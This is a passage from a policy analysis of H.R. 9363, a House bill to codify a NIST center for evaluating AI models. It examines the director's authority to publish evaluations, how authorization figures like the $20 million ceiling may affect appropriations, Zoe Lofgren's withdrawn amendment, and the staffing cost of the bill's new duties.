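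H.R. 9363 would give the director legal authority to decide whether to publish an evaluation. If another official ordered the center to withhold a report, the director could cite the statute in refusing, but could be fired the same day. A requirement to publish at least a summary of each evaluation, with exceptions for classified and company information, would give the director a stronger legal basis for refusing. The committee moved slightly away from mandatory publication when it deleted the original bill's duty to publish standards and guidelines.

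### Whether codification brings money later

Supporters of codification may hope it leads to larger appropriations. The center has little need of a new law to satisfy the House rule against unauthorized appropriations, because NIST's existing powers probably already authorize its work and the House waived the rule for the FY2026 bill.

Congress regularly funds programs whose authorizations have expired. CBO counted about $516 billion in appropriations for such programs in FY2024. Medical care for veterans was the largest, and Congress has increased its funding many times since its authorization of appropriations expired in 1998.

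These figures show that a program can do well in appropriations without a current authorization, but not whether a new authorization helps. Comparing authorized programs with unauthorized ones would not settle the question either, because the support that gets a program authorized would often get it funded anyway.

Comparing one program's funding before and after codification is somewhat more informative. Congress gave the Minority Business Development Agency $48 million in FY2021, the last year before codification, and $70 million in FY2023. The new statute may have helped, but Democrats controlled both chambers when Congress passed those increases and had made minority-owned businesses a priority. The $70 million was still only 64 percent of the $110 million a year that the law authorized. NIST's AI work did worse, since its FY2026 funding was still below the amount Congress had authorized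 for FY2021.

H.R. 9363 might help the center more through the annual report on its budget and staff shortages. Members of NIST's legislative committees could give those figures to the appropriators. The report would also make it harder for NIST to shrink the center quietly within its lump-sum appropriation. Preparing it would take staff time, but would cost far less than the expansion it might help justify.

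### The $20 million figure as a ceiling

If H.R. 9363 were already law, the administration's FY2027 request for the center would exceed the authorized $20 million by about $7 million.

The limit would be hard to enforce. The House and Senate rules apply to the text of a spending bill, which usually contains no separate amount for the center that a member could challenge. If Congress wrote $27 million for the center into an appropriations act, the act would normally prevail over the lower authorization because it would be the later and more specific law.

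The political risk is greater. Negotiators dividing a small research budget need a reason to choose one number over another, and they might choose $20 million because it would be the only figure for the center that Congress had enacted. They might also treat it as a maximum and settle for less. NIST's AI work now receives about 59 percent of its last authorized amount. At that share, the center would get $11.8 million, hardly more than it has today. NIST's laboratories received about 82 percent of their authorized amount in FY2024, a share that would give the center $16.3 million. These shares come from other programs and may not apply to the center, but both results are well below the administration's request.

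The bill would also keep the figure at $20 million for six years. At 3 percent annual inflation, $20 million in FY2032 would buy about as much as $17 million in FY2027.

Zoe Lofgren's withdrawn amendment, published by the U.S. House, would have replaced the six-year authorization with $38 million for FY2027 alone. Of that, $10 million would have repaid an existing loan to the Department of Commerce. The amendment does not specify the lender or what the loan paid for. The remaining $28 million matches the larger of NIST's two figures for the center in the FY2027 request.

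A single-year authorization would have made Congress revisit the question soon, with better information about what the center needed. It would also have left the center without an authorized sum from FY2028 onward if Congress failed to act. The 2024 Senate bill avoided setting a ceiling by naming no sum for the institute. Having no figure would suit the center better than having one its supporters consider too low, though it would leave them without a number to cite when they asked appropriators for more.

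### Duties without money

Even a small new duty costs money. CBO's *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) estimated that a House bill to have NIST track security flaws and incidents involving AI would cost $3 million over five years, if Congress provided the funds. That is about $600,000 a year, or 5 percent of the center's present budget.

The committee approved H.R. 9363 alongside a similar bill and five others that would assign work to NIST. If each of these six cost as much as CBO's estimate for the 2024 bill, together they would take $3.6 million a year from NIST's research money, nearly a third of what the center receives. Other parts of NIST would do some of this work, and the real costs could be quite different.

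H.R. 9363 would add to the center's work even if it ran no additional tests. The center would have to define the systems the law covers, set up a process for classified evaluations and help prepare the annual report. The three amendments the House Science Committee adopted would also add to its research. If the center has 16 to 26 people, assigning two of them full time to the definition and the report would take up 8 to 13 percent of its staff.

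Those tasks have deadlines, so Congress would notice if the center missed them. The duty to evaluate models has no deadline or minimum number of evaluations. A director short of staff could therefore finish the paperwork, run fewer tests, and still comply with the law.

Ted Lieu's rival House bill, H.R. 8516, would require the center only if money is available. That condition would protect NIST from a duty it could not afford, but it would also give an administration that disliked the center a reason not to establish it. H.R. 9363 has no such condition, so NIST would have to pay for the center from its existing research budget.
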